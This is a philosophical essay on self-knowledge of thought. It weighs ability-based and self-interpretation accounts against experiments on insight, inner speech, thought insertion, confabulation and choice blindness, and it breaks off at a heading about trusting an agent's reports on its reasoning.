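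If Strawson is right, someone multiplying 17 by 4 asks themselves the question, and the answer 68 then comes to mind without their choosing it. This is awkward for Roessler, who explains people's knowledge of their thoughts by their knowledge of what they are intentionally doing. It matters less to Ryle or Boyle, because people exercise many abilities without choosing the result. Someone who hears a sentence in their own language can't decide what to understand by it, but understanding it still takes an ability. Similarly, the person doing the sum can recognise 68 as the answer and carry on from it even though they didn't choose it. Strawson's argument also applies more to the answer than to the question, since the person doesn't wait to see which sum they are doing.

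Psychologists have measured how much warning people get before an answer comes to them. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, compared ordinary problems with "insight" puzzles, which people supposedly solve suddenly. In one puzzle, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake after 60 days, and the solver must say when they covered half of it. In the second of two experiments, 73 students attempted five algebra problems and five such puzzles. Before starting each set, they ranked the problems by how likely they were to solve them and estimated their chances. They had up to four minutes for each problem, and every 15 seconds they marked a line running from cold to hot to show how close they felt to the answer. The predictions below come from the 48 students who solved some problems of each kind and failed at others.

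| | Algebra | Insight puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of success that students gave themselves | 73% | 59% |
| Problems they solved | 55% | 34% |
| Correlation between a student's own ranking and their results | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Correlation between the problems' general difficulty and a student's results | 0.60 | 0.77 |

For the puzzles, the students' rankings predicted their results no better than chance. Their ratings of how close they felt to the answer climbed gradually before they solved an algebra problem but hardly rose before they solved a puzzle. With both kinds of problem, the whole group's success rate predicted a student's results better than the student did. Metcalfe and Wiebe concluded that the students had no privileged access to how well they would do. That conclusion concerns only their knowledge of how hard a problem would be. Students who misjudged how close they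 were to the answer still knew what they were thinking about, such as lilies.

Algebra differs from lily puzzles in many ways besides suddenness, which weakens the comparison. Later researchers have therefore used a single kind of problem and asked people after each solution whether they had an "Aha!" experience. Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016), in *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, showed 51 people videos of 32 magic tricks and asked how each one worked. They found no difference in warmth between solutions that came with an "Aha!" and those that didn't.

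Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues (2018), in *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles*, did find a difference. They gave 36 people sets of three words, such as "power", "shoe" and "radish", and asked for a fourth that forms a compound with each (here, "horse"). On a scale from 0 to 4, warmth rose by 2.59 points over the last three ratings before an Aha! solution and by 1.43 points before other solutions.

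Neither result is decisive. Hedne and colleagues could use only 212 of 971 solutions in their main comparison, mostly because people had given too few ratings before answering. In the word puzzles, the ratings were spaced too far apart to show whether warmth jumped at the end or rose gradually. Laukkonen and Tangen (2018), in *How to Detect Insight Moments in Problem Solving Experiments*, tested whether warmth ratings agree with reports of insight, using 20 puzzles and 80 students. Students reported an insight 76 per cent of the time when warmth hadn't risen before the answer, and 51 per cent of the time when it had. Problem by problem, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.08.

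One reason may be that people are poor judges of how they reached an answer. Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, asked 377 students for the first move they thought of on each of four puzzles. Students reported the strongest Aha! when their first move was already right. If an Aha! marked a sudden change of approach, it should have been strongest in those who started wrongly and then got the right answer. Wiley and Miller suggest that people infer an Aha! from cues such as how pleased they are to have the answer or how easily it came, though they accept that some students may have changed their approach before reporting a first move.

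Moroshkina, Pavliuchik and colleagues (2024), in *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty*, found that ease played a similar role when 160 people solved rebuses, puzzles that hide a phrase in the way its words appear on the page. People's first impression of a rebus's difficulty predicted their solving time less well when the Aha! was stronger. This suggests that an Aha! partly reflects an answer coming more easily than expected.

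*Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation* reviews studies in which people who were thinking aloud stopped talking before an insight. An ability-based account predicts this silence. If people can say where they are in a task because they are ready for the next step, they should be able to do so in algebra, where they can usually see a next step, but not in problems where they can't see one. An account on which people overhear their inner speech also predicts the silence, since there may be nothing to overhear until the answer comes.

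The reports of an Aha! support Carruthers's account, which predicts that people infer from such cues how they reached a solution. Being able to solve a puzzle doesn't seem to include knowing what process produced the solution. On the other hand, students who have fallen silent still know which puzzle they are working on. Carruthers can say that they see it in front of them, but people also know which problem they are stuck on when they are out for a walk and can't see it.

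### Thoughts that seem passive

Ryle gives one explanation of how people know that they are doing a sum and another of how they learn from their unstudied talk. This may suggest that people know their active thinking by doing it but have to notice thoughts that merely strike them. Roessler, who calls such views "bifurcationist", replies that thinking can be passive in several ways, none of which supports having two accounts.

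A daydreamer may be passive in the sense that she has no goal. Roessler quotes Brian O'Shaughnessy on people who natter away, saying the first thing that comes into their heads. O'Shaughnessy treats Molly Bloom's monologue at the end of James Joyce's *Ulysses* as a silent example of this. Only association and inclination lead her from one remark to the next, but she is still talking, and he thinks talking is always intentional. So she can know each remark as the person making it, even if she doesn't know where her thoughts are heading.

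A thought can also be passive in the sense that nobody chose its content. But the multiplier's conclusion that the product is 408 is passive in this sense too, even though it comes at the end of thoroughly active reasoning. People can also feel passive towards a thought because they disown it, as when they feel a flash of spite at a friend's success. Yet they may also disown a spiteful remark they deliberately made to themselves.

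These kinds of passivity don't coincide, so anyone who wants two accounts has to say which kind requires the second. Roessler seems right about this, but it doesn't follow that a single account covers everything. When a jingle runs through someone's head unbidden, they aren't saying it. Roessler can deny that this is thinking, but the person still knows about the jingle, apparently by noticing it. So people seem to have at least one way of knowing what is going through their minds that doesn't depend on their doing it.

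Mind-wandering is a harder test, because people often don't notice it. In "Zoning out while reading" (2004), Schooler, Reichle and Halpern describe experiments in which they interrupted readers and asked whether their attention had wandered. Readers often said that it had, although they hadn't yet noticed this themselves. A defender of Ryle can point out that they could answer as soon as someone asked, and that he required only this readiness. But they were trying to read, and would presumably have returned to the text if they had realised they were daydreaming. They were ready to report the daydream but couldn't yet act on the fact that they were having it, so they didn't yet know this fact, on the view that knowing a fact means being able to act in the light of it. A source-based theorist can explain their answers more simply by saying that the question led them to check what they were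 thinking.

### Thoughts without words

Albert Einstein, quoted by Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks, said, "I very rarely think in words at all," and added that he might try to put a thought into words afterwards. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has collected many such reports by experience sampling. People carry a beeper that goes off at random, note what they were experiencing just before the beep, and go over it later in a detailed interview. In a 2008 study, Heavey and Hurlburt took ten samples from each of 30 students. They found inner speech in 26 per cent of the samples and unsymbolized thinking, Hurlburt's term for a definite thought without words or images, in 22 per cent.

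Hurlburt and Akhter (2008) give the example of Abigail, who was expecting a lift from her friend Julio. When the beeper went off, she was wondering whether he would be driving his car or his pickup truck. She was sure she was wondering this, but reported no words and no picture of either vehicle.

If Abigail is right, she had no inner speech to overhear. Byrne could add a rule about inner pictures to his rule about the inner voice, but it wouldn't help with a thought that involves neither. Carruthers replies that people in Abigail's position interpret themselves so quickly that they don't notice doing it. He argues that in many of these cases an observer who knew the person's circumstances might have attributed the same thought to them. That seems unlikely here, because an observer who knew about the lift might guess that Abigail was thinking about Julio, but would hardly guess that she was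 wondering which vehicle he would bring.

Carruthers can also question the reports. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), in a review also called *Inner Speech*, mention the worry that Hurlburt's long interviews may change the experiences people report. They also describe Fernyhough's distinction between expanded inner speech, which keeps the sounds and turn-taking of conversation, and condensed inner speech, which comes close to what Vygotsky called "thinking in pure meanings". Perhaps Abigail's thought was inner speech so condensed that she didn't recognise it as words. But this would not help Carruthers much, since he holds that people become aware of what they are thinking through the sensory part of inner speech, and condensed speech has lost most of its sensory part.

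Some people report having little or no inner speech. In 2024, Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed the name "anendophasia" for its absence and compared 46 adults who reported low levels of inner speech with 47 who reported high levels. The low group remembered words less well and had more trouble judging whether words rhymed. The two groups did equally well at switching between tasks, an ability psychologists had linked to silent self-instruction. In a 2025 commentary, Lind questioned whether anyone completely lacks an inner voice, and a low score on a questionnaire doesn't prove that someone never talks to themselves.

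The results suggest that the reports reflect a real difference in how people think. If people know what they are thinking mainly by overhearing their inner speech, those with less of it should know less about their thoughts, unless images make up for it. Nedergaard and Lupyan didn't test this. Researchers could also test it by having people repeat the days of the week aloud, which interferes with inner speech, and then asking them at random moments what they were thinking. In the studies Alderson-Day and Fernyhough discuss, researchers use this technique to measure how much worse people do at a task, not what they can say about their thoughts.

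An ability-based theorist expects Abigail to know what she was wondering, because words were never the source of her knowledge. But Bar-On and Roessler have mostly written about thoughts that people put into words. Ryle's idea of readiness applies more easily, since Abigail was ready to say what she was wondering and to be satisfied when she saw the truck. Her readiness is less informative than in the case of the sum, because idle wondering has no later steps that would go wrong if she lost track of it.

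### Saying what one already thinks

If people can know a wordless thought, it is unclear why they would then tell themselves what it is. This question is part of Jorba's puzzle about self-talk, which consists of three claims that seem incompatible: people talk to themselves, they know what they intend to communicate, and what they say to themselves informs them of it.

Carruthers rejects the second claim, and Geurts, who thinks self-talk serves to strengthen commitments, rejects the third. Jorba argues that in some cases all three claims are true. In these cases, a person first has a definite thought without words, then selects words for it and prepares their sounds, but doesn't say them aloud. They already knew the thought but now know it differently, much as naming an emotion may change how someone knows it. Jorba doesn't think all self-talk is like this. Some thoughts remain wordless,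 and sometimes saying the words is itself the thinking.

People sometimes reject a word because it isn't what they meant, which is hard to explain if they had no grasp of the thought before finding the word. *When Inner Speech Misleads* (2018) suggests a further reason for putting thoughts into silent words. People who talk aloud can examine what they said, but others hear it too, which may be embarrassing or even dangerous. Inner speech lets people express a state of mind and reflect on it in private.

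This gives overheard speech a useful role, but not the one it has in Byrne's account, because the person knew something about the thought before there was anything to hear. José Luis Bermúdez gives words a larger role, holding that people can think about a thought only if they hold it in mind in inner speech. Bernués and Jorba (2025) assess this view critically in *Bermúdez's view on inner speech*. On Bermúdez's view, Abigail could wonder about the truck without words, but she couldn't reflect on her wondering until she had put it into words. Ryle could accept this, since he requires only that she be able to put it into words when the beeper goes off.

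### Thoughts that seem to belong to someone else

In 1970, the psychiatrist C. S. Mellor reported on a woman who said that the thoughts of Eamonn Andrews, a television presenter, came into her mind. She compared her mind to a screen on which he flashed them. Christopher Frith, in a 1992 book on schizophrenia, quotes a patient who said that thoughts such as "Kill God" came from a man called Chris. These patients say that another person's thoughts occur in their own minds, which psychiatrists call thought insertion. They don't say that they hear a voice, or that someone has persuaded them of something.

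In *When Self-Consciousness Breaks* (2000), G. Lynn Stephens and George Graham distinguish having a thought occur in one's mind from being its author. People usually conflate the two when they call a thought their own. The patient who reports "Kill God" accepts that the thought occurs in their mind but denies being its author, so the report isn't a contradiction.

To explain the denial, Stephens and Graham argue that people regard themselves as the author of a thought when it makes sense given what they think they believe and want. A devout person may be unable to see "Kill God" as something they would think. If the thought also seems intelligent and purposeful, they conclude that someone else is its author. An obsessive thought may seem just as foreign, but on this account it doesn't seem to express anyone's purpose, so people don't attribute it to someone else.

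This account fits "Kill God" better than it fits thoughts that would be unremarkable if the patient didn't disown them. It also makes authorship depend on how people see themselves. Healthy people often have thoughts that don't match how they see themselves. These thoughts may shock them, but they usually conclude that they are less kind or devout than they had supposed.

In a 1999 article, the philosopher John Campbell proposes that inserted thoughts result from a fault in how thoughts are produced. He builds on Frith's idea that the brain keeps a copy of its instructions for a movement and compares it with the movement that follows. When the two match, people feel that they made the movement. Campbell suggests that thinking works similarly. A person's beliefs and desires lead to an instruction to form a certain thought, and the brain compares a copy of that instruction with the resulting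 thought. If the copy is missing or the comparison fails, the person is aware of the thought but doesn't feel that they produced it.

Campbell's account explains why even a dull thought can seem alien. Critics can object that people don't plan their thoughts in advance, as Strawson's argument suggests, but an instruction in the brain needn't be a plan that the person has in mind. The account has more trouble explaining why patients attribute the thought to someone else. A healthy person with a jingle in their head doesn't feel that they are producing it, yet doesn't suppose that the composer is putting it there. So the lack of a sense of authorship can't fully explain why patients attribute the thought to another person.

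*When Inner Speech Misleads* offers a way to fill this gap. People who know a language hear the speaker's hostility in an insult, not just sounds, much as someone familiar with apples sees an apple and not just a round green shape. If inner speech also presents the speaker's state of mind, it can mislead by presenting a person's own state of mind as someone else's. The patient might then experience "Kill God" as Chris's thought without inferring whose it is.

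Source-based accounts explain one part of these reports well. The patient knows what the thought is but denies thinking it, so people can be aware of a thought without knowing it as its author. If everyone has to interpret their inner speech, some people will probably misinterpret who is speaking. It is harder to explain why other people almost never make this mistake. *Bayes and the first person* (Knappik 2018) proposes that people interpret their inner speech in order to control it, and that this process weighs probabilities in a way that favours the correct interpretation. The paper uses the same model to explain thought insertion.

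Under Byrne's rule, someone whose inner voice speaks about God can conclude only that they are thinking about God. The patient could accept this and still insist that Chris wants God dead. But the rule also doesn't explain how healthy people know that the thought is theirs, which they seem to know without having to ask themselves.

Ability-based accounts explain this more easily. The person multiplying doesn't identify the author of "now the fours", because they know the words as part of what they are doing. Without that knowledge, the words should seem to happen to the person, which is roughly what the patients describe. But an ability-based theorist also has to explain how the patient knows what the words are without appealing to the patient's authorship. It seems best to say that the patient notices the words, as people notice a jingle. If so, the patient may report the words accurately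 and still be wrong about where they came from.

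## Experiments on people's reports of their own reasoning

Healthy people can also be right about what they thought or did and wrong about where it came from. Psychologists call it "confabulation" when someone sincerely gives a false account of their own reasons or mental processes. Carruthers relies heavily on experiments that produce confabulation to argue that people know their judgements and decisions only by interpreting themselves. In other experiments, people think aloud or state the rule they are following, and what they say closely matches what they do.

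The researchers in these two sets of experiments mostly asked different questions. Suppose someone is working out 17 × 24. A friend could ask which step they are on, what they are considering, why they chose to split up the 24, or what caused them to choose that method. The cause might be a poster of a similar sum that they passed in the corridor and have forgotten. An ability-based account predicts that people will answer well about the steps and the considerations they are using, since they couldn't do the task without keeping track of these. It gives no reason to expect them to know about the poster.

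### What caused a response

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. They drew on an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Two cords hung from the ceiling of a laboratory full of poles, clamps and other objects, and Maier asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other. People easily found some solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, but Maier kept asking for a different one. Once someone had been stuck for several minutes, he casually set a cord swinging as he wandered about the room. Within 45 seconds, the person typically tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum, and caught it while holding the other cord.

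When Maier asked people how they had got the idea, they gave answers such as "It just dawned on me." A professor of psychology described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned Maier's hint. Maier also showed some people a weight twirling on a cord before he gave them the real hint, the swinging cord. The twirling weight didn't help solve the problem, but they all said that it had helped them and that the swinging cord hadn't.

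Nisbett and Wilson also ran their own experiments. In one, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer suggested that it had affected them, virtually everyone denied it. In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. On average, learning the relevant pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. They almost never gave the word pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

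These answers may not be as wrong as they look. Since 10 per cent of students gave the expected word without learning the pair, about half of those who gave it after learning the pair would probably have given it anyway. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people in their experiments may often have been right that something else mattered more. A shopper who says they chose a pair of stockings for its knit may also be correctly reporting what they considered. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers wait to choose until they have seen the later items. If so, position could have determined a shopper's choice even though the shopper was thinking only about the fabric.

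Nisbett and Wilson think people answer questions about why they did or felt something by judging what would plausibly have influenced them. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may just have asked themselves why people enjoy parties, and then checked that nobody they strongly disliked was there. If this is right, an outsider who shares the same assumptions should answer as accurately as the person who had the experience.

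Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read the file of an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. They varied whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it described her as academically outstanding, whether it said she had spilled coffee during her interview, and whether it said she had been in a car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader judged the applicant in four respects and said how each of these five factors had influenced her judgments. Other women, the observers, saw no file and guessed how such factors would influence their judgments. The table gives the correlations.

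| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and the actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she was | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers were accurate only about intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count, and there the observers' guesses were just as accurate. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

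That standard is sensible, but this experiment made it hard to meet. Each correlation compares group averages for just five facts. To find the effect of the coffee, the researchers compared people who had read about it with people who hadn't. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, object that nobody can remember why they responded differently from people in another group, because their thinking never included that comparison. A reader might remember thinking "how clumsy" and still not know whether she would have liked the applicant less or more without the coffee.

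Ericsson and Simon also complain that some of the questions invited people to theorise. In one experiment Nisbett and Wilson describe, people took a dummy pill that supposedly caused palpitations and trembling, and then tolerated four times as much electric current as people who could blame these symptoms only on the shocks. The interviewer told them they had taken more shock than average and asked, "Why do you suppose you did?" People could answer this with little attempt to remember what they had thought, and a typical answer was that they used to build radios and had perhaps got used to shocks. But the interviewer then asked whether they had thought about the pill during the shocks, and they typically said they had been too worried about the shocks to think about it. Only three of the 12 reported the reasoning that the researchers thought had produced the effect. Perhaps the other nine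 were wrong about what they had thought, or perhaps the pill affected them without any such thought.

### Why people chose

The most striking confabulations come from patients whose surgeons cut the main bundle of nerves between the brain's hemispheres to treat severe epilepsy. Researchers can then show a picture to one hemisphere without the other receiving it. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech and the right hand, while the right hemisphere controls the left hand.

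In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to a split-brain patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. They asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked him why, he replied that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which gave this answer, had not seen the snow. In a case that Carruthers discusses, researchers showed the instruction "Walk" to a patient's right hemisphere. The patient got up to leave and, when they asked where he was going, said he was getting a Coke.

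An ability-based account can explain why these patients didn't know their reasons. The hemisphere that answered hadn't chosen the shovel, so it had no practical knowledge of the choice. The patient's failure to notice that anything was missing is harder to explain. If he normally knew why he was pointing at something because he had decided to point at it, we might expect him to be puzzled when his hand moved without such a decision, but he answered as readily as anyone else would. An ability-based theorist has to accept that people can lack this knowledge without noticing.

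Researchers have since produced something similar in people with intact brains. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and, for some pairs, asked the participant to explain the choice. On three trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

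Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. The figure was still no more than 26 per cent after counting everyone who claimed in a later interview to have noticed something. Participants noticed no more often when the two faces looked very different than when they looked alike. Most explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap judged those explanations to be as detailed, emotional and confident as the others.

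Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Some participants explained their choice by features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so their explanations can't have been true. Others said they had chosen a woman because she was smiling, although the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. They were still reporting something about their original choice.

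The effect extends beyond faces to jam and tea. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) had people choose between two jams or two teas, secretly switched the contents of the containers, then asked people to sample their choice again and explain it. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, which applies the method to investments and pensions, reports that earlier experiments found the effect even when researchers took account of attention and engagement in the task.

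Choice blindness is good evidence that people can't tell a true explanation of their choice from an invented one by how confident they feel. It is weaker evidence about what they knew while choosing. When participants pointed at a photograph, they could presumably have said which one they were pointing at. They were later mistaken about which face they had chosen because someone they had no reason to distrust handed them the wrong photograph. Once they had accepted it, they naturally looked at it for something attractive to mention.

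It also matters that nothing further depended on the choice, so participants could forget the face they had chosen and look at the next pair. In contrast, someone who has worked out that 17 × 20 is 340 needs that number for the next step, and would probably object if a friend handed them a slip of paper with 430 on it. By Ryle's argument about serial operations, people have a reason to keep track of the 340 but not of the face.

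### Steps and considerations

On Ericsson and Simon's model, people can report whatever they are currently attending to, which they hold briefly in short-term memory. Some of this is already in words and they only have to say it aloud, but they must first put the rest into words, as when they describe an image. In both cases their thinking should go on as before, though perhaps more slowly. But when researchers ask people to explain themselves, or to describe things they wouldn't otherwise attend to, people have to produce new information, which may change how they do the task.

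Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, tested this prediction against 94 comparisons between people who talked while doing a task and people who did it silently. The studies involved nearly 3,500 people. Simply thinking aloud had no detectable effect on performance (the correlation was −0.03), but people who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than those who worked silently. Talking tended to slow people down, whatever the instructions.

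This is reassuring for Ryle, whose whistler would lose concentration each time he announced what he was whistling. It seems people can often say what they are thinking without doing the task worse, so researchers can find out what they are ready to say while they are still working. The result also fits the more modest version of Ryle's view, that people can say what they are doing more easily than they can explain it. If they already had the explanations ready, giving them shouldn't change how well they do. But the meta-analysis measured how well people performed, not whether their reports were true, so they might have described steps they weren't taking without it affecting their performance.

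The best evidence Ericsson and Simon cite for the accuracy of people's reports comes from card-sorting experiments. In 1962 William Verplanck reported that the rules people stated did not match their behaviour. When he and Stuart Oskamp rewarded correct placements, people put about 72 per cent of the cards in the right pile but stated a correct or closely related rule only 48 per cent of the time. Don Dulany and Daniel O'Connell replied that with two piles, a person who is guessing gets half the cards right. If people knew the answer on 44 per cent of trials and guessed on the other 56, they would be right on 44 + 28 = 72 per cent. So they knew where to put the card about as often as they could state the rule. When Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

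Such close agreement doesn't prove that people were looking inward and describing what they found. Someone who says "smooth edges go on the left" may then put the card on the left because they just said so. This would fit an account like Moran's, on which people know what they will do by making up their minds, but also one on which they hear their own instruction and obey it. In a later study by Schwartz, people gave their reasons for placing each card, and the reasons were consistent with the placement on all but two of 1,962 trials. This makes it less likely that they were merely obeying their own instructions, but someone can also make up a consistent reason by looking at where they put the card.

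Ericsson and Simon accept that reports leave things out, especially steps that practice has made automatic. In a 1935 experiment by Rees and Israel, people solved a long series of anagrams whose letters were scrambled in the same simple order. When an anagram had two solutions, they chose the one that fitted the pattern, but they didn't report noticing it. When the researchers scrambled the letters in a more complicated way, people did notice. In a study by Dean and Martin, people learned to pair syllables, often by way of a linking word from an earlier list. After ten extra rounds of practice, they reported fewer links. So people can lose the ability to report a step while getting better at the task. This is a problem for the view that being able to do a task always includes being able to describe it.

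Skilled people may also do a task differently when they have to explain it. In a study of clinical judgement, psychologists who had to talk through their assessments took two or three times as long as usual and seem to have weighed the evidence differently. Ericsson and Simon suggest that the psychologists normally recognised a pattern, but had to reason their way to a conclusion when talking through the assessment.

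The same model suggests a different reading of Maier's experiment. According to Ericsson and Simon, everyone who described solving the problem in more than one step mentioned the hint. Those who didn't mention it said the solution had come in a single step. Perhaps the swinging cord led them to the solution so directly that they had no intermediate thoughts to remember. This explains the omissions well, but it doesn't explain why people credited the twirling weight.

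Nisbett and Wilson disagree with Ericsson and Simon less than their papers' titles suggest. They grant that people know what they are attending to, what they plan, whether they are pursuing a particular intention, and often the intermediate results of their thinking. They say the professor did imagine monkeys, but imagining monkeys wasn't the process that solved the problem. By the same reasoning, someone multiplying 17 by 24 doesn't know how their brain produced the 340, but does know that they have reached 340 and intend to do the fours next, which is all Ryle claimed.

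### How people weigh their options

People choosing a flat consciously consider its size and location, but they may not know how much each one counted. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 participants in the United States. In three of them, people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch, which varied in nine features. They then reported how much weight they had given each feature and whether they had used certain shortcuts, such as looking at only one feature. The researchers compared these reports with the weights and methods that best explained the choices.

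For homes, the average correlation between the weights people reported and the weights in their choices was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. For films, it was 0.57. Between 35 and 47 per cent of people correctly identified their whole method, compared with about 17 per cent by chance. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists and others in the field to predict the results for homes. These experts predicted the proportion of people who would identify their method almost exactly, but on average expected a correlation of only 0.44 for the weights.

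About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. But the average correlations fell only to 0.75 and 0.82 when the researchers excluded these people. A more serious limitation is that the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. People who make 100 similar choices after being told this may settle on a policy and follow it, whereas people choosing stockings in a shop probably don't.

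Morris and colleagues also applied Nisbett and Wilson's test. They showed new participants all the choices one person had made and paid them according to how accurately they worked out that person's weights and method. These observers were less accurate than the choosers, even though the choosers weren't paid for accuracy. The choosers' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' reports did for choices of homes, and five times as much for choices of films. Observers with a similar background to the chooser did no better than others, so the choosers probably weren't just relying on assumptions common among people like themselves.

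Farber (2026) found much less self-knowledge among 471 people who chose between foods. Only 12.9 per cent of them ranked as most important the feature that had mattered most in their choices, while picking one of the nine features at random would have been right about 11 per cent of the time. But each person made only 27 choices, which is little evidence of how they weighed nine features. Someone may also sincerely rank nutrition first as a matter of principle and still choose by taste. That person would be wrong about how they choose, but perhaps not about what they consider important.

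### Whether the pattern favours either account

People report most accurately when asked what they are doing or considering, and least accurately when asked about causes that played no part in their deliberation. Both ability-based theorists and Carruthers would expect this.

| Question | What an ability-based account predicts | What self-interpretation predicts | What the experiments found |
|---|---|---|---|
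| Which step are you on? | Good answers, except where practice has made steps automatic | Good answers, since people can usually see their work and hear their inner speech | Stated rules and actions nearly always agreed |
| What are you considering? | Good answers if people are using it to decide | Good answers if it shows up in words, images or feelings | Choosers usually reported their weights well, and better than observers |
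| Why did you choose that? | Good answers if people chose for a reason and still remember it | Plausible answers, whether or not they are true | People readily explained choices they hadn't made |
| What caused your choice? | Answers no better than an observer's | Answers no better than an observer's, unless inner speech or feelings help | Often wrong, and close to observers' guesses |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, either. Nisbett and Wilson write that they picked their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. People in the card experiments had a clear rule to find and spoke as they placed each card, while people in the experiments on causes often had to answer a question they had never considered. None of these researchers asked the same people about both the steps and the causes of the same piece of reasoning, so we can't tell how much of the difference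 is due to what people were asked.

The results for choosers and observers don't settle whether people know their reasoning by direct introspection either. Morris and colleagues think the choosers' advantage probably comes from direct introspection. But Carruthers allows people to use their own inner speech, images and feelings as evidence, and the observers had only a list of choices. A chooser who silently said "too much traffic" forty times would have good evidence, which nobody else had, about how much weight they gave to traffic.

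### What follows from confabulation

In *Self-Knowledge and Consciousness of Attitudes*, Peters (2014) sets out Carruthers's argument from confabulation. Carruthers argues that if people knew their own attitudes directly, they shouldn't confabulate them without realising it, but sometimes they do. Besides split-brain patients and choice blindness, he cites experiments in which people believed they had decided on a movement that somebody else had made, or that researchers had influenced with magnetic brain stimulation. In other experiments, people's posture or nodding affected which attitudes they ascribed to themselves. None of these people noticed that they were interpreting themselves. Carruthers concludes that people's feeling of knowing their own minds directly is no evidence that they do.

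Carruthers seems right about how self-knowledge feels. The patient presumably felt much the same when he explained the shovel as when he explained the chicken, so an ability-based theorist can't rely on how effortless self-knowledge seems.

But the first premise is too strong. Critics reply that errors in some cases don't show that people rely on interpretation in all of them. Everyone has a blind spot in each eye, which the brain fills in so well that people hardly ever notice it, but this doesn't show that people never see what is in front of them. Similarly, people might know their reasons without interpretation when they have acted on them, and interpret themselves when they haven't, without noticing the difference.

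Carruthers can answer that his theory is simpler, because it explains the true reports and the false ones by a single process. He can also reasonably ask anyone who adds a second way of knowing to say when people use it, since otherwise the theory will fit any result. An ability-based theorist can partly meet this demand by predicting that people will confabulate mainly about things they did for no reason or for a reason they have forgotten. This prediction fits the cases of the stockings and the patient's shovel, but it fits choice blindness less well, since some participants had as long as they liked to choose and presumably had reasons.

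Peters grants Carruthers, for the sake of argument, that people know their attitudes only by interpretation, but denies that this makes the attitudes unconscious. To know that they believe something, people have to classify their state as a belief, but they can have access to the state without classifying it, by using it to reason, plan and speak. So someone might use the judgement that 17 × 4 is 68 in the next step of a calculation, even if they would need to interpret themselves to say that it was a judgement and not a guess. If Peters is right, the experiments on confabulation may show how people misdescribe their attitudes, but not what they can do with those attitudes before describing them.

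### Experiments that could separate the accounts

Researchers could give observers more of the chooser's evidence by repeating the study by Morris and colleagues with choosers who think aloud, and letting observers hear the recordings. If the observers did as well as the choosers, this would suggest that people could know how they choose by interpreting what they say to themselves. If the choosers still did much better, words alone couldn't explain their advantage, although Carruthers could say that they also had images and feelings as evidence.

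The recordings would also help test people's reports of what caused their choices. *How does explicit reliability guide choices?* describes experiments in which people drew on sources of differing reliability and, after each choice, rated how much one of them had influenced it. The researchers defined a source's influence as how much it changed the person's likelihood of making that choice. With a similar measure, researchers could ask each person about both the source they had been considering and the source that had made the most difference, and see which answers were more accurate.

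Another experiment could give people misleading evidence about their place in a task. Suppose they learn an unfamiliar cipher and use it to encode messages on a screen, one step at a time. Researchers interrupt them at random moments to ask which step they are on. Just before some of these interruptions, the screen highlights a step they have already finished. If people work out their place by interpreting evidence, the highlighting should sometimes lead them to name the wrong step even when they would have carried on correctly. If their reports draw on the same grasp of the task that guides their work, they should usually name the wrong step only when they would also have taken the wrong one next. Researchers would need to let some people continue without questioning them, because giving a wrong answer might make someone lose their place.

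If people often named the wrong step but would have carried on correctly, this would count heavily against an ability-based account, at least if they were still working carefully and the cipher's steps hadn't become automatic with practice. If reports and next steps went wrong together, Carruthers could reply, as he did about the clowns on Jupiter, that people can say something true before they have interpreted it. But then something other than interpretation would make their reports correct.

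## When an agent's report on its reasoning can be trusted

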